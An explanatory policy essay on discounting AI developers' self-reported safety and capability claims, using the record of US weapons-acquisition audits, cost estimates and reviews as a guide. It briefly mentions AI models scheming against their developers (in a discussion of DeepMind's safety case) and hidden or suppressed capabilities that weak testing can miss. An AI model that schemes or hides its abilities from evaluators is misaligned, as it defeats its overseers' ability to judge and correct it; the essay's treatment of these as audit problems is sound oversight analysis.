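# How governments can discount AI developers' claims: evidence from defense audits

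## Why a developer's own account needs weighing

Companies that build advanced AI systems test those systems themselves and publish the results. Governments rely on these accounts when they buy AI, write rules for it and judge how dangerous a new model might be. Officials have to decide how far to discount a claim, which means lowering their confidence in it or adjusting its figure because of who made it and how such claims have turned out before.

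Governments have only a few years of experience with AI on which to base a discount for developers' claims, but they have far more with weapons. Since the 1960s the US Department of Defense has bought aircraft, ships and missiles based on promises about cost, schedule and performance, and auditors have later compared those promises with what was delivered. The most prolific of these auditors is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes programs that pass their early reviews on "paperwork and promises rather than actual product performance".

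### The developer's position

An AI developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems came up and how the model scored on internal tests. Much of this information stays inside the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders know even less about systems that a company uses only in-house. To establish that the law covers such a system, a regulator needs to know its computing power, capabilities and uses. But according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the regulator often cannot demand those facts until someone has established that the law covers the system.

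The developer also gains from being believed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that the company deciding whether a model is safe to release also wants to release it quickly and keep its place in the market. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that developers, or contractors working for them, carry out the risk evaluations of some prominent models. Outsiders who see confidential material usually work under private contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. Readers of the published results have little way of knowing "whether negative findings were softened or withheld" (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

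Ignoring developers would still be a mistake. They know their systems better than anyone else does, and an official who discarded their reports would often have nothing to replace them with.

### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

A purchase starts when a military service, such as the Army or the Navy, has a need it wants to meet. The service sets up a program office, which is a government team led by a program manager, and companies bid for the work. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), a firm has reason to underestimate its costs to win the contract because it can often negotiate the overruns later, when the Pentagon has more invested.

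A defense program spends some years working on its riskiest technologies before development approval, the decision to let it enter full development (once Milestone II, now Milestone B). At that point, the approving official and the program manager sign a baseline for judging later cost, schedule and performance, according to a Congressional Research Service overview from about 2014. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2022) reports that the review typically lasts more than six months and involves hundreds of people. The review is most demanding for major programs, those above the legal cost threshold for the fullest oversight. Major programs also need an independent cost estimate, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. An office outside the service running the program makes that estimate.

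Full development turns the design into a working system. Most developmental testing takes place in this phase, according to the National Academies' *Industrial Methods for the Effective Development and Testing of Defense Systems* (2012). The contractor or the program office checks whether the system meets its specifications. But a radio can meet every specification on the bench and still be useless to a tired soldier in the rain. Operational testing is a harder test of whether typical users can do the job with the system, and keep it working, in realistic conditions.

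Production begins at a low rate, partly to supply units for operational tests, and speeds up once officials are satisfied. In the 156 completed programs that McNicol studied, the median time from the start of full development to the end of production was 13 years. Major programs still run late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that they take over 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable capability.

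### Optimism, selection and misstatement

The A-12 Avenger II was a stealth bomber that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy's carriers. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026), Wayne Abba, who worked in the Pentagon office that analyzed contract costs, describes what went wrong. Secrecy rules kept the office from seeing the A-12's figures until March 26, 1990. Its analysts then concluded that costs would exceed the contract's ceiling by at least $1 billion, although the Navy and both contractors had projected that costs would stay under it.

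John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, called the two chief executives on April 13. General Dynamics conceded a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it said the companies could absorb, while McDonnell Douglas conceded nothing. On April 26 the Secretary of Defense announced that the program would continue. About a month later the contractors admitted that it would run a year late, that they could not absorb the overrun and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications. The Secretary ended the contract the following January.

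Part of this was sincere optimism, where people believe their own mistaken forecast. *How the A-12 Went Down*, an April 1991 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the contractors misjudged how hard such an aircraft would be to build. Asking people to be honest does little to correct this kind of error. Betti had asked Navy and contractor managers to name any "storm clouds on the horizon", but the projections stayed optimistic.

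Another problem was selective reporting, in which the figures passed on may all be true but unfavorable ones are withheld. A Navy inquiry found that the cost-tracking systems at both plants were excellent and that the analysts had read the trends correctly. But one admiral had suppressed the bad news so that it would not distract a senior official from approving the next step. The contractors had also seen the growing gap between plan and reality, and had not told the Navy in good time.

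Deliberate misstatement differs in that the person reporting knows the statement is false. GAO's *Navy Contracting* (1986), a review of the Trident submarine program, found that the contractor had inflated its reports of construction progress to qualify for more early payments.

Optimism, selective reporting and deception need different remedies. Optimism tends to err in one direction, so a government can correct for it using a record of past forecasts. Selective reporting calls for access to the underlying data. A determined liar may defeat both remedies, so an auditor has to inspect the system itself. Brundage and colleagues apply this idea in a four-level scale for AI audits, on which only the highest level can rule out serious deception by the company. As of January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

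Outsiders often cannot tell the three apart, though. A cost estimate that includes large savings from a new design tool looks the same whether the engineers believed in the savings or the program manager needed a smaller number. In 1991, the Department of Defense's Inspector General reviewed savings that the A-12 contractors had assumed in their financial reporting and called them "overly optimistic and potentially unsupported", which does not establish the motive.

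### What AI developers claim, and where

A developer's interest pushes different kinds of claims about AI in different directions. A capability claim concerns useful work, such as writing software. A dangerous-capability claim concerns the harm a model could do or help someone else do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge; psychological manipulation; AI research; and the ability to act autonomously. A safeguard claim is a claim that a protection works, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon.

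A developer benefits from high capability scores when selling to customers, but from low ones when a regulator might restrict a dangerous model. The same skill can attract a customer and worry a government, as when a bank's security team wants a model that finds flaws in software. With both audiences, the developer benefits if its safeguards look strong. These are only tendencies, and a company seeking investors might emphasize a danger to show that its model is powerful.

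Half-hearted testing also leads developers to understate a model's usefulness and overstate its safety. A model that performs a task in a fair test can do the task, but one that fails may still have the ability if the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. The *Singapore Consensus* treats better ways of drawing out hidden or suppressed abilities as an open research problem.

Defense contractors' incentives also reverse over time. A contractor bidding for work wants its costs to look low, but a sole supplier negotiating a price has reason to make them look high. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Toh and Gledhill (2025) count more than 20 reports by the Pentagon's Inspector General since 1998 on contractors who overcharged. One describes an aircraft soap dispenser that Boeing sold at over 80 times the commercial price. An official who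 had learned only that contractors understate their costs would have adjusted Boeing's figure upward instead of downward.

Most of what AI developers tell the public about risk appears in system cards and safety frameworks. A system card reports the developer's own tests of a particular model, including its scores and its behavior when users try to misuse it, along with the dangers the company looked for and the protections it added. System cards often cite outside findings as well. A safety framework sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger, such as adding protections or delaying a release.

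An AI company's safety framework resembles a weapons program's baseline, since the company sets it before the results come in, and its system card resembles a report on developmental testing. But a government official has to approve a weapons baseline, while an AI company writes its own framework and can give itself leeway. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the public cannot rely on OpenAI's framework to prevent harm.

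Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind wrote one to show that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found important gaps in the argument and attributed them to the immaturity of the whole field, which makes them closer to sincere error than to concealment.

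### Who does the checking

In July 2026, GAO published its 24th annual assessment of weapon programs, covering 104 of the most expensive. GAO works from program documents, interviews and questionnaires that program offices fill in, so even its figures come from the people it audits. The Defense Department's internal Inspector General investigates waste and misconduct. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation ("the test office"), which Congress created in 1983, oversees operational testing. Cost estimators on the Secretary of Defense's staff produce independent estimates.

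Much of the statistical work comes from two government-funded research organizations, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses. McNicol wrote for the institute after overseeing Pentagon reviews of the military services' cost estimates.

AI has no body with a record that long. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed problems found in these tests.

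### What the audit record measures

A base rate is how often claims of a given kind have proved wrong in the past. McNicol provides one for weapons, based on unit cost growth, the percentage by which the final cost per weapon exceeds the baseline after adjusting for inflation and quantity. Of 110 major programs that won development approval when defense budgets were tight, 36 had unit cost growth of more than 50 percent. If budgets are tight and an official knows nothing else about a new baseline, they could start from a chance of about one in three that unit cost growth will exceed 50 percent.

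That starting point would be far too pessimistic for a program approved when budgets are generous. Average cost growth was 46 and 37 percent for programs approved in the two periods of tight budgets between 1965 and 2009, against 18 and 2 percent in the two generous periods. A new project's reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to supply its base rate, and choosing it takes judgment. Developers tend to argue that their project belongs in a better class than the one the auditor chose. *Extreme Cost Growth* (Lorell, Leonard and Doll, 2015), a study of six Air Force programs, advises planners to take the costs of predecessor programs seriously and to be skeptical of claims that a new approach will cut them substantially.

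The contrast between lean and generous years also shows the record's main limit, which is that unit cost growth cannot be read as a rate of contractor dishonesty. Contractors bid, but the program office proposes the baseline and senior officials approve it. McNicol argues that program managers lower their estimates when money is short because their programs must compete for it, and that their superiors let some of these estimates through. Unit cost growth therefore reflects promises that the military services made together with contractors.

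Much of the cost growth arose after the original promise was made. For tight-budget periods, McNicol attributes about 55 percent of the growth to unrealistic baselines, just over a third to later changes in what the program was to deliver and about 10 percent to poor execution. These shares are rough and rest on an unpublished Pentagon database. RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth*, a 2008 study of 35 programs, attributes more than two-thirds to decisions, most of them changes to quantities, requirements and schedules. The estimates differ partly because RAND includes the effect of buying more or fewer weapons and McNicol removes it. A change in quantity also complicates the A-12 figures. GAO reported in December 1990 that the estimated cost of each aircraft had risen from about $87 million to more than $100 million within a year, but the planned purchase had fallen from 858 aircraft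 to 620 in the meantime.

A check can pass a wrong claim, which is a miss, or flag a sound one, which is a false alarm. The Pentagon's aircraft review of April 1990 was a miss, even though the Pentagon already had the correct warning. Betti knew of the billion-dollar estimate but gave it little weight. He thought Gary Christle, the head of Abba's office, was very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on A-12 data. The Inspector General later faulted Betti for failing to reconcile the two sets of numbers, and Betti resigned.

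A stricter check will usually catch more wrong claims but also raise more false alarms, which delay useful weapons or keep safe AI models out of use. False alarms are also harder to count than missed errors. The A-12's overrun came to light within weeks, but when officials heed a warning, they generally change or cancel the program, so nobody learns whether the original promise would have held.

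## 1964 to 1980: review before full development

Until the 1960s, a Secretary of Defense could start or cancel a weapon program but had no regular procedure for deciding whether one was ready to proceed. Robert McNamara introduced such a procedure in a February 1964 directive, which required a military service to get the Secretary's approval before taking a major program into full development. The Secretary's staff first examined the plans, using information the service supplied. The Pentagon's comptroller could block spending on any program that went ahead without permission. McNicol (2018), in *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, found the same basic arrangement still in place more than four decades later.

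### McNamara's total packages

In 1965 McNamara split the approval into two steps to suit total package procurement. Under these contracts, each company bid fixed prices for development and production together, and usually for some later maintenance as well. The first step let competing companies, usually at least two, spend up to six months preparing detailed bids. The second let the service pick a winner. McNamara wanted to use these contracts wherever practicable.

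Bidders had a reason to be careful because they would be held to their production price for years, but they had to set that price before anyone had developed the weapon. Once the service had signed, the Secretary had no further approval point. McNicol identifies ten completed programs that used such contracts, six of them approved after McNamara left office. Unit costs grew by more than 50 percent on nine of the ten, including 77 percent on the C-5A transport aircraft and 263 percent on the SRAM, a nuclear missile that bombers carried. On the tenth, the Maverick missile, they grew by 1 percent.

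### Packard's changes

David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, became Deputy Secretary of Defense in 1969 and changed the rules that July. He kept the approval system but ruled out total package contracts and discouraged fixed prices for development. Where a lot of development remained, the new policy favored contracts that reimbursed a company's costs.

Packard's best-known policy, "fly before you buy", added a risk-reduction phase before development approval. In that phase, a service had to show that the critical technologies were mature enough to go ahead. The policy meant more testing of the riskiest ideas before anyone committed to a baseline, though it did not guarantee a working prototype. Reviewers had to judge maturity without the numerical scale that the Pentagon adopted later.

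Packard also required separate approvals for development and production, usually several years apart. Companies generally earn more from production, and they now had to finish development to the Pentagon's satisfaction before they could start producing.

The review became more thorough. A council of senior officials replaced looser consultations, and each program needed a paper stating its goals for cost, schedule and performance. From 1972 the council also received an independent cost estimate. Between approvals, though, Packard relaxed control. Contractors no longer had to file the detailed progress reports that McNamara had required, and the services ran their own programs if they stayed within the agreed goals.

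### Measuring the effect

Researchers disagreed for decades about whether any of this reduced cost growth, as McNicol recounts. Dews and colleagues at RAND concluded in 1979 that it had. A year later Asher and Maggelet, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, reviewed the data without formal statistics and concluded that it had not. In 1993 Drezner and colleagues, also at RAND, argued that the improvement disappeared once they accounted for how long programs lasted. Later studies mostly examined reforms made after the early 1970s and found that these had not helped.

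McNicol returned to the original question, using major programs that received development approval between fiscal years 1965 and 2009. The database includes 311 of these programs, 58 of which the Pentagon cancelled. The main analysis covers the 156 that had finished by the end of fiscal year 2016 and had usable cost figures.

Unit cost in this study is the cost of development and production divided by the number of weapons bought, so it changes with the size of the order even when nobody has made a mistake. If a service spends $1 billion developing a missile and $10 million building each of 100 copies, the unit cost is $20 million. If it buys only 50, the unit cost rises to $30 million because the development cost is spread over fewer missiles. Weapons also tend to get cheaper to build as a factory makes more of them. McNicol therefore estimated what the final unit cost would have been if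 the service had bought the number in its baseline.

Budgets were tight both before and after Packard's changes, which makes the comparison fairer. The table covers the 110 completed programs approved in tight-budget years. The last column shows how many of them McNicol classed as statistical outliers, with growth of at least 134 percent.

| Approved in fiscal years | Main change in the rules | Completed programs | Average unit cost growth | Extreme cases |
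|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | McNamara's review | 16 | 74% | 3 |
| 1970–1980 | Packard's changes | 49 | 37% | 0 |
| 1987–1989 | Closer links between approvals and budgets | 11 | 34% | 1 |
| 1990–1993 and 2001–2002 | New acquisition chief, shorter chain of command | 15 | 40% | 0 |
| 1994–2000 | More commercial buying, lighter oversight | 19 | 31% | 1 |

Average growth halved after 1969, but the first group had only 16 programs, and growth varied widely within both groups. In the raw comparison, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time on one statistical test and 10 percent on another.

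McNicol got a much firmer result from a model that also accounted for the budget climate when each program was approved and the years it later spent in tight and generous budget periods. In that model, growth was 57 percentage points lower under Packard's first set of rules than under McNamara's, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The model explains only about a quarter of the variation between programs, so it predicts the growth of individual programs poorly.

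The data also go against Drezner and colleagues' objection. Programs that run longer tend to show more cost growth, especially when they continue into a period of generous budgets. In McNicol's sample, the 1970s programs lasted an average of 15.1 years, compared with 13.1 for the earlier programs. Of the 49 programs from the 1970s, 42 continued into a generous period, compared with 4 of the 16 earlier ones. Both differences should have made Packard's record look worse.

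Most of the improvement came from a drop in the share of programs with extreme cost growth. Three of the 16 programs approved before Packard's changes had extreme growth, compared with two of the 94 approved in tight years afterwards. McNicol found no significant difference at the lower thresholds of 50 and 100 percent. An official judging a new baseline in 1975 could worry less about extreme growth, but still had good reason to expect a sizable overrun.

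The end of total package contracts accounts for part of this. When McNicol removed programs with those contracts, average growth was 65 percent before 1969 and 35 percent after, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. But two of the 12 remaining early programs had extreme growth, while none of the 46 from the 1970s did. McNicol thinks the risk-reduction phase and the more orderly review probably account for the rest, because they set a minimum standard for how realistic baselines had to be.

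None of the later reforms up to 2009 brought a further significant fall. McNicol attributes this to the Pentagon keeping the core of Packard's review through dozens of procedural changes. However, the later groups are small, and a modest improvement could easily go undetected among 11 or 15 programs with such varied results.

### What the remaining growth consisted of

Programs that passed Packard's review still had a lot of cost growth. The 45 completed programs approved between fiscal years 1987 and 2002 averaged 37 percent growth, which happens to match the figure for the 1970s. McNicol broke this growth down using the unpublished Pentagon database that the rough shares given earlier came from.

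Pentagon analysts had separated the cost of added capability from the cost of what they called "mistakes". Added capability accounted for about a third of the increase, or 12 of the 37 percentage points. The other 25 points came from unrealistic baselines, later mismanagement and outside events such as budget cuts that slowed a program down.

To separate the effect of unrealistic baselines from other causes, McNicol looked at programs approved from 1981 to 1986, when money was plentiful. Their cost growth from mistakes of all kinds averaged only 4 points. If their baselines were realistic, those 4 points must have come from mismanagement and outside events. Subtracting the same 4 points from growth in the tight years leaves 21 points for unrealistic baselines. Analysts call unrealistic baselines errors of inception, because they are present from the start, and call later management failures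 errors of execution. Using the 4 points for both periods is the weak step, since programs short of money may suffer more disruption than well-funded ones.

Two space programs show why cost growth from added capability should be treated separately. In December 2002 the Pentagon ordered that the Global Broadcast System, a military satellite broadcasting network, switch to internet technology, and extra war funding paid for new receivers. The system's unit cost rose because the Pentagon chose to buy something better. The cost of the SBIRS-High missile-warning satellites also rose during those years, but that money paid for capability the original baseline had already included at an unrealistic price.

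McNicol's 2022 revision of a later paper on root causes gives a much lower estimate for errors of inception. It replaces an argument in the 2020 original that McNicol had come to consider methodologically weak. McNicol now starts from the model's figure of 78.3 percent for McNamara's years and treats all of it as errors of inception. Subtracting the 58.5-point drop under Packard's first set of rules leaves 19.8 points for an ordinary program approved on a tight budget. For a high-priority program, the result is only 3.6 points. The average across all the tight-budget programs approved after Packard's changes is 11.7 points, or just under a third of total growth. Added capability and errors of execution together account for about 22 points.

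McNicol sees no basis for calling either estimate more reliable, although the 2022 paper's summary still describes unrealistic baselines as the largest source of growth. On these figures, the original promise accounted for between 12 and 21 of the 37 points. Someone forecasting eventual government spending might reasonably add the full 37 percent to a new baseline, but that figure overstates how unrealistic the promise was because it includes the cost of improvements that nobody had promised.

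### How scarce money distorts a promise

Officials decide whether to approve each program for development one at a time, with no limit on the combined cost of the programs they approve. In the annual budget, however, the Secretary of Defense gives each service a spending ceiling, so a new weapon has to compete with the service's other needs. According to McNicol, this competition leads program managers to lower their estimates.

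A manager can make a weapon appear cheaper in many ways without changing it. The manager can assume that the factory will learn quickly, that future budgets will pay for a fast production rate, or that engineers can reuse a lot of old software. Assuming a low weight for an aircraft is a common method, because estimators use weight to predict cost. Each assumption requires some judgment, so a reviewer who thinks it optimistic will often struggle to prove it wrong.

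Senior officials had their own reasons to accept optimistic estimates. When money is short, an optimistic baseline can look better than canceling, delaying or slowing programs, or settling for less capable weapons. Some officials also thought cost growth did little harm, because a weapon would cost the same in the end whatever its initial budget. McNicol replies that the extra money usually comes from slowing other programs, which makes each of their weapons more expensive. McNicol had earlier estimated this added cost at 2 to 8 percent of the cost of all major programs.

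If competition for money makes baselines unrealistic, programs that face less of it should have more realistic ones. McNicol tested this on 33 programs that supplied a central platform for one of a service's main combat missions, such as the F-22 fighter. After allowing for budgets and policy, their cost growth was about 16 percentage points lower than that of other programs. Chance would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time, so the result only modestly supports the explanation.

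Another result complicates the theory. McNicol compared programs approved under Packard's rules when budgets were tight, excluding those approved from 1994 to 2000. Cost growth averaged 15 percent for programs that finished before budgets recovered and 45 percent for those that continued into one period of generous budgets. Reviewers could not have known at approval which programs would finish early, so the two groups' baselines were probably about equally optimistic.

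The extra cost growth appeared when there was money to pay for it. Some services used the money to add capability, and others used it to make up the shortfall in programs that had been underfunded from the start. If a program built on an optimistic promise got no extra money, it could produce a weapon that did less than planned, and an auditor looking only at cost would miss this.

### The late 1990s and the limits of the comparison

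The 31 percent average for programs approved between 1994 and 2000 includes some of the worst results since the 1960s. During those years Pentagon leaders cut oversight staff and tried to buy weapons on more commercial terms. Some contracts made a company responsible for the performance of a whole system while the government took a smaller role. Officials wrote the savings they expected from these changes into baselines, in at least some cases over the objections of independent cost analysts. Unit cost growth reached 299 percent on SBIRS-High and 251 percent on a new family of satellite launchers, though the whole-system contracts were not the only cause.

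The average leaves out many of the troubled programs because they were unfinished when McNicol did the analysis. Eleven unfinished programs from those years had average growth of 110 percent, and four had more than doubled in unit cost. Combining all eleven with the 19 completed programs gives average growth of about 60 percent.

*Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Tate and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study that did include unfinished programs, shows the rebound. Average growth in production costs was 90 percent before Packard's changes, 36 percent from 1970 to 1980 and 78 percent from 1994 to 2000. Extreme cases again accounted for the increase. Seven of the 27 programs in the 1994 to 2000 group had growth of at least 143 percent, and without them the group's average was only 18 percent.

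Extreme cost growth fell when the Pentagon tightened its oversight and returned when it loosened that oversight, which strengthens the case for Packard's review. But new kinds of contract also appeared in the late 1990s, and McNicol suspects that these did more damage than the general loosening. McNicol and colleagues found a clear increase in extreme cases, but the rise in average growth was significant on one test and not on another.

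Counting only completed programs may also make cost growth look too low for the most recent ones. A program approved in 2009 had about seven years to finish in time for the 2018 study, but the median program took 13. The average growth of 2 percent for programs approved from 2003 to 2009 therefore comes from 11 that finished unusually fast. The averages exclude cancelled programs, so a failure like the A-12 would not count as cost growth.

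All of the study's evidence about the period before Packard comes from 16 programs approved over five years, and no comparable group stayed under the old rules after 1969. Packard also made about half a dozen changes at once, so deciding which of them mattered requires historical judgment. The averages don't show how the review worked, either. McNicol and colleagues think officials may have corrected bad plans, or the services may have stopped submitting them because they knew a review was coming.

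Any delay caused by the review is even harder to measure. By the early 1980s officials worried about how long new weapons took to reach the forces, and the risk-reduction phase was one possible reason. But the Pentagon's regular reports on major programs generally omit the date when that phase began, so McNicol could not readily calculate how much time it added.

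## 1972 to 2023: cost estimates from outside the program

Packard's review at first relied on prices supplied by the services that wanted the weapons. In 1972 the Pentagon set up the Cost Analysis Improvement Group to give senior officials a second opinion. The office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) now does this work. Its analysts estimate a weapon's cost from what similar weapons have cost, and officials can compare that estimate with the service's own.

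### Pricing a weapon from past programs

Analysts start with a detailed description of the proposed weapon and divide it into parts, such as the engine, the airframe and the software. For each part, they look up what contractors spent on comparable parts in earlier programs. According to the Department of Defense's *FY 2016 Annual Report on Cost Assessment Activities* (2017), analysts also make extensive site visits and study the program's performance so far. As the program proceeds, they update the forecast with its actual costs.

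Suppose the Army expects each guidance unit for a new missile to cost $1 million because the factory will use a faster process. If comparable units have cost about $1.5 million, an outside analyst starts from that figure and asks for evidence that the new process will save the difference. CAPE assumes that contractors and the government will perform as they have on past programs. But it bases this assumption on programs the Department considers successful, so its estimate could still be too low for a program that goes badly.

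A cost estimate can depend heavily on which past programs it uses. In 2016 the Air Force based its estimate for replacing the Minuteman III nuclear missile mainly on the Minuteman and Peacekeeper programs. CAPE added data from the Navy's Trident II missile and a missile-defense interceptor, and its estimate was 35 percent higher. No recent program was closely comparable, and many of the older records were unreliable or missing. The Department acknowledged that any estimate for the new missile would be very uncertain.

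Outside estimates are sometimes lower. In the same year, CAPE's estimate for a new Army vehicle radio was 25 percent below the Army's, because CAPE expected competition between makers of a similar radio to lower the price.

Outside analysts still have to price the program that the service describes. *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005) notes that cost estimators are generally not equipped to analyze a weapon's engineering or judge a contractor's abilities. If a service wrongly assumes that a new sensor will work, the outside estimate may well include the same mistake.

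### How the office gained its powers

For its first 20 years, the Cost Analysis Improvement Group mostly reviewed estimates from cost staff at the services' headquarters and replaced the parts it disagreed with. Sometimes it gave officials a written judgment of the risk instead of its own estimate. A 1983 law required officials to consider an independent estimate before approving full development, and again before production. For programs that the Secretary of Defense's staff oversaw, the estimate had to come from an organization outside the control of the service responsible for the weapon.

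The group took sole responsibility for these estimates in 1992 and had enough staff for them by early fiscal 1994. Around the same time, it got more time for each estimate and better access to program offices and contractors.

Even then, an outside estimate rarely replaced the service's. According to McNicol and colleagues, reviews in the 1980s and 1990s followed largely unwritten rules. Officials used the service's figure unless someone objected. Objections usually came when the outside estimate for a major part of the cost was more than 10 percent higher than the service's. The two sides then argued over specific items, such as spare parts or how quickly the factory would learn to build the weapon. The official in charge could accept the outside figure for one item and keep the service's figures for the rest.

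Congress created the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 and made its director a presidential appointee who needs Senate approval. By early 2017, Pentagon policy was to budget programs at CAPE's estimate unless the approving official chose another. The military services also had to commit enough money to cover their own official estimates.

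Under the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*, no major program can enter full development or production without an independent estimate that CAPE's director has either produced or approved. In January 2017, the military services had the authority to approve 63 of the 109 major programs themselves. For those programs, a service's own cost agency normally makes the estimate and CAPE reviews it. The agency is outside the service's chain of command for buying weapons, but it is still part of the service.

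### Cost growth before and after 1972

Early attempts to judge the estimates looked at whether cost growth fell after the group began work. McNicol and colleagues give these averages for procurement cost, which covers producing the weapons but not developing them:

| Approved in fiscal years | Programs | Average procurement cost growth | Programs with growth above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1973, before the group had a full year of influence | 15 | 30% | 6 (40%) |
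| 1974–1983 | 40 | 16% | 8 (20%) |
| 1984–1992 | 57 | 16% | 11 (19%) |
| 1993–1997 | 26 | 18% | 10 (38%) |

The percentages are lower than those for unit cost growth under Packard's rules, partly because they leave out development costs and some of the cost of capability added later. They also include programs approved when budgets were generous.

Average growth nearly halved after the group began work, but the table cannot show how much of that fall came from the group's estimates. The Pentagon was also developing a process for questioning the services' figures, which might have made them more realistic even without a second estimate. Generous budgets from 1981 to 1986 probably helped too. The first set of programs also has only 15 members, so a few with very high growth could have raised its average considerably.

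The share of programs with cost growth above 30 percent doubled after 1992, even though the group had more staff and better information, so the quality of the estimates alone doesn't easily explain the last row. McNicol and colleagues say that the Pentagon enforced its policy on realistic costs less strictly during those years, and better estimates do little to limit cost growth if officials are free to ignore them.

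### Testing the estimates one by one

McNicol and colleagues therefore compared individual estimates with later costs. They knew of no earlier published attempt, although the Pentagon had been using independent estimates for more than 30 years.

Missing records limited the study. The researchers looked for the outside estimate and the service's own estimate for 63 major programs approved for development between 1985 and 1998. They found both for only 30 programs, and five of those were unusable for other reasons. Of the remaining 25, 17 dated from 1994 or later, so the results mostly describe the group after it had gained staff and access.

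The researchers compared only procurement costs, after adjusting for inflation, changes in quantity, and capability that the service had chosen to add. They counted an estimate as acceptable if the eventual cost was within 25 percent of it. The upper limit came from a 1982 law that made the Pentagon justify larger overruns to Congress, and the lower limit was arbitrary.

| At development approval | Estimate | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
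|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates roughly agreed (17 programs) | Service and outside | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Outside estimate more than 10% higher (8 programs) | Service | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| | Outside | 2 | 4 | 2 |

When the two estimates roughly agreed, officials took the service's figure as realistic, and it proved acceptable for 14 of the 17 programs. For two others, the service's figure was too low and the group had missed it. When the outside estimate was more than 10 percent higher, the service's figure proved too low in six of eight cases, and the other two warnings were false alarms.

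The count of 14 acceptable estimates depends on a judgment about what caused the overruns. Ten of the 17 programs stayed within the 25 percent limits, six went over, and one came in far under. McNicol and colleagues counted the estimates for four of the six overruns as acceptable because an earlier study had suggested that something other than the original estimate was largely to blame. They had no time to examine those four cases in detail. If all four explanations are wrong, the share of acceptable estimates falls from about 80 percent to about 60 percent.

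The ratings depend even more on judgment for the eight programs with a higher outside estimate. The researchers could not calculate a suitable cost growth figure for four of them. Two of these had used unprecedented contracting strategies, the Pentagon had cancelled another during development, and the fourth had been restructured after first failing to win approval. In each case the outside analysts had identified a major reason the service's figure was unrealistic, and later events largely confirmed their view. The researchers therefore rated the service's estimate too low and the outside one acceptable, without showing that the outside figure was within 25 percent of the final cost.

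Only four of the eight programs could be scored numerically. The service's estimate was too low for two, acceptable for one and too high for one. The researchers rated none of the four outside estimates acceptable. They rated two too low, though both were well above the service's figures, and two too high, though one of these fell just inside the limit. The group's warnings were therefore better evidence that something was wrong with a service's estimate than of what the weapon would cost.

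The cost data also ended in 2001, only three to seven years after the 17 most recent programs were approved. The researchers thought this was long enough to give a reasonable indication of final costs, but the study would have missed any later overruns.

In 14 of the 25 programs, the funding in the approved baseline was significantly lower than both estimates. Officials had probably sometimes approved a different version of the program from the one the analysts had priced, but the Pentagon kept no clear record of how it had set the funding. Part of the apparent error in an estimate could therefore have come from a mismatch between the estimate and the approved budget.

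### Does a higher estimate make itself come true?

Opponents of a higher estimate often argued that budgeting for it would make it self-fulfilling. A program manager with more money has less reason to resist a contractor's price or a general's request for extra features. The final cost might then match the outside estimate, even though the weapon could have been built for less.

McNicol and colleagues looked for two signs that a program had received too much money. One was that officials later cut its budget and it still delivered everything promised. The other was that the service added features without needing more money.

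Only one of the 25 programs was funded at the full outside estimate, which was nearly double the service's own. The service added significant features but received extra money for them. After the researchers adjusted for those features and a smaller order, the program still cost 20 to 25 percent more than the outside estimate. They found no evidence that it had been overfunded.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, because the service's original budget would have been far too small unless the extra money itself drove up costs. But one program cannot settle the general question. Nobody could observe what the program would have cost on the smaller budget, and the researchers acknowledged that ordinary waste would be hard to find in the records.

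The Pentagon later tried to budget realistically without relaxing pressure on costs. Its policy was to budget for CAPE's estimate, but it also told program managers to set a lower "should cost" target and look for savings. If a realistic budget works as intended, cost growth falls because the initial budget is closer to the actual cost, even if the weapon is no cheaper.

### CAPE's account of its own record

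In 2022 the House Armed Services Committee asked for a review of CAPE's effectiveness and complained that the office sometimes lacked transparency. The Office of the Secretary of Defense replied with *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023), which gave a very favorable account. It reported median cost growth of 27 percent for major programs that won development approval in the ten years before the 2009 act, and 3 percent for those approved in the ten years after. The median difference between CAPE's estimates and the services' had fallen from 6.9 percent to 2.1 percent.

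The newer programs had started ten years after the older group, so they had had much less time to overrun. When the report appeared in January 2023, the youngest had been in full development for less than four years and the oldest for less than 14. Many of the newer programs probably had years of spending ahead, going by McNicol's 13-year median.

A fair comparison would measure both groups at the same age, for example five years after approval. The text of the 2023 report doesn't describe such an adjustment. It calls a similar improvement in operating and support costs "an early indication" because that figure covered only four years of newer programs, but it doesn't include a similar warning about the 3 percent figure.

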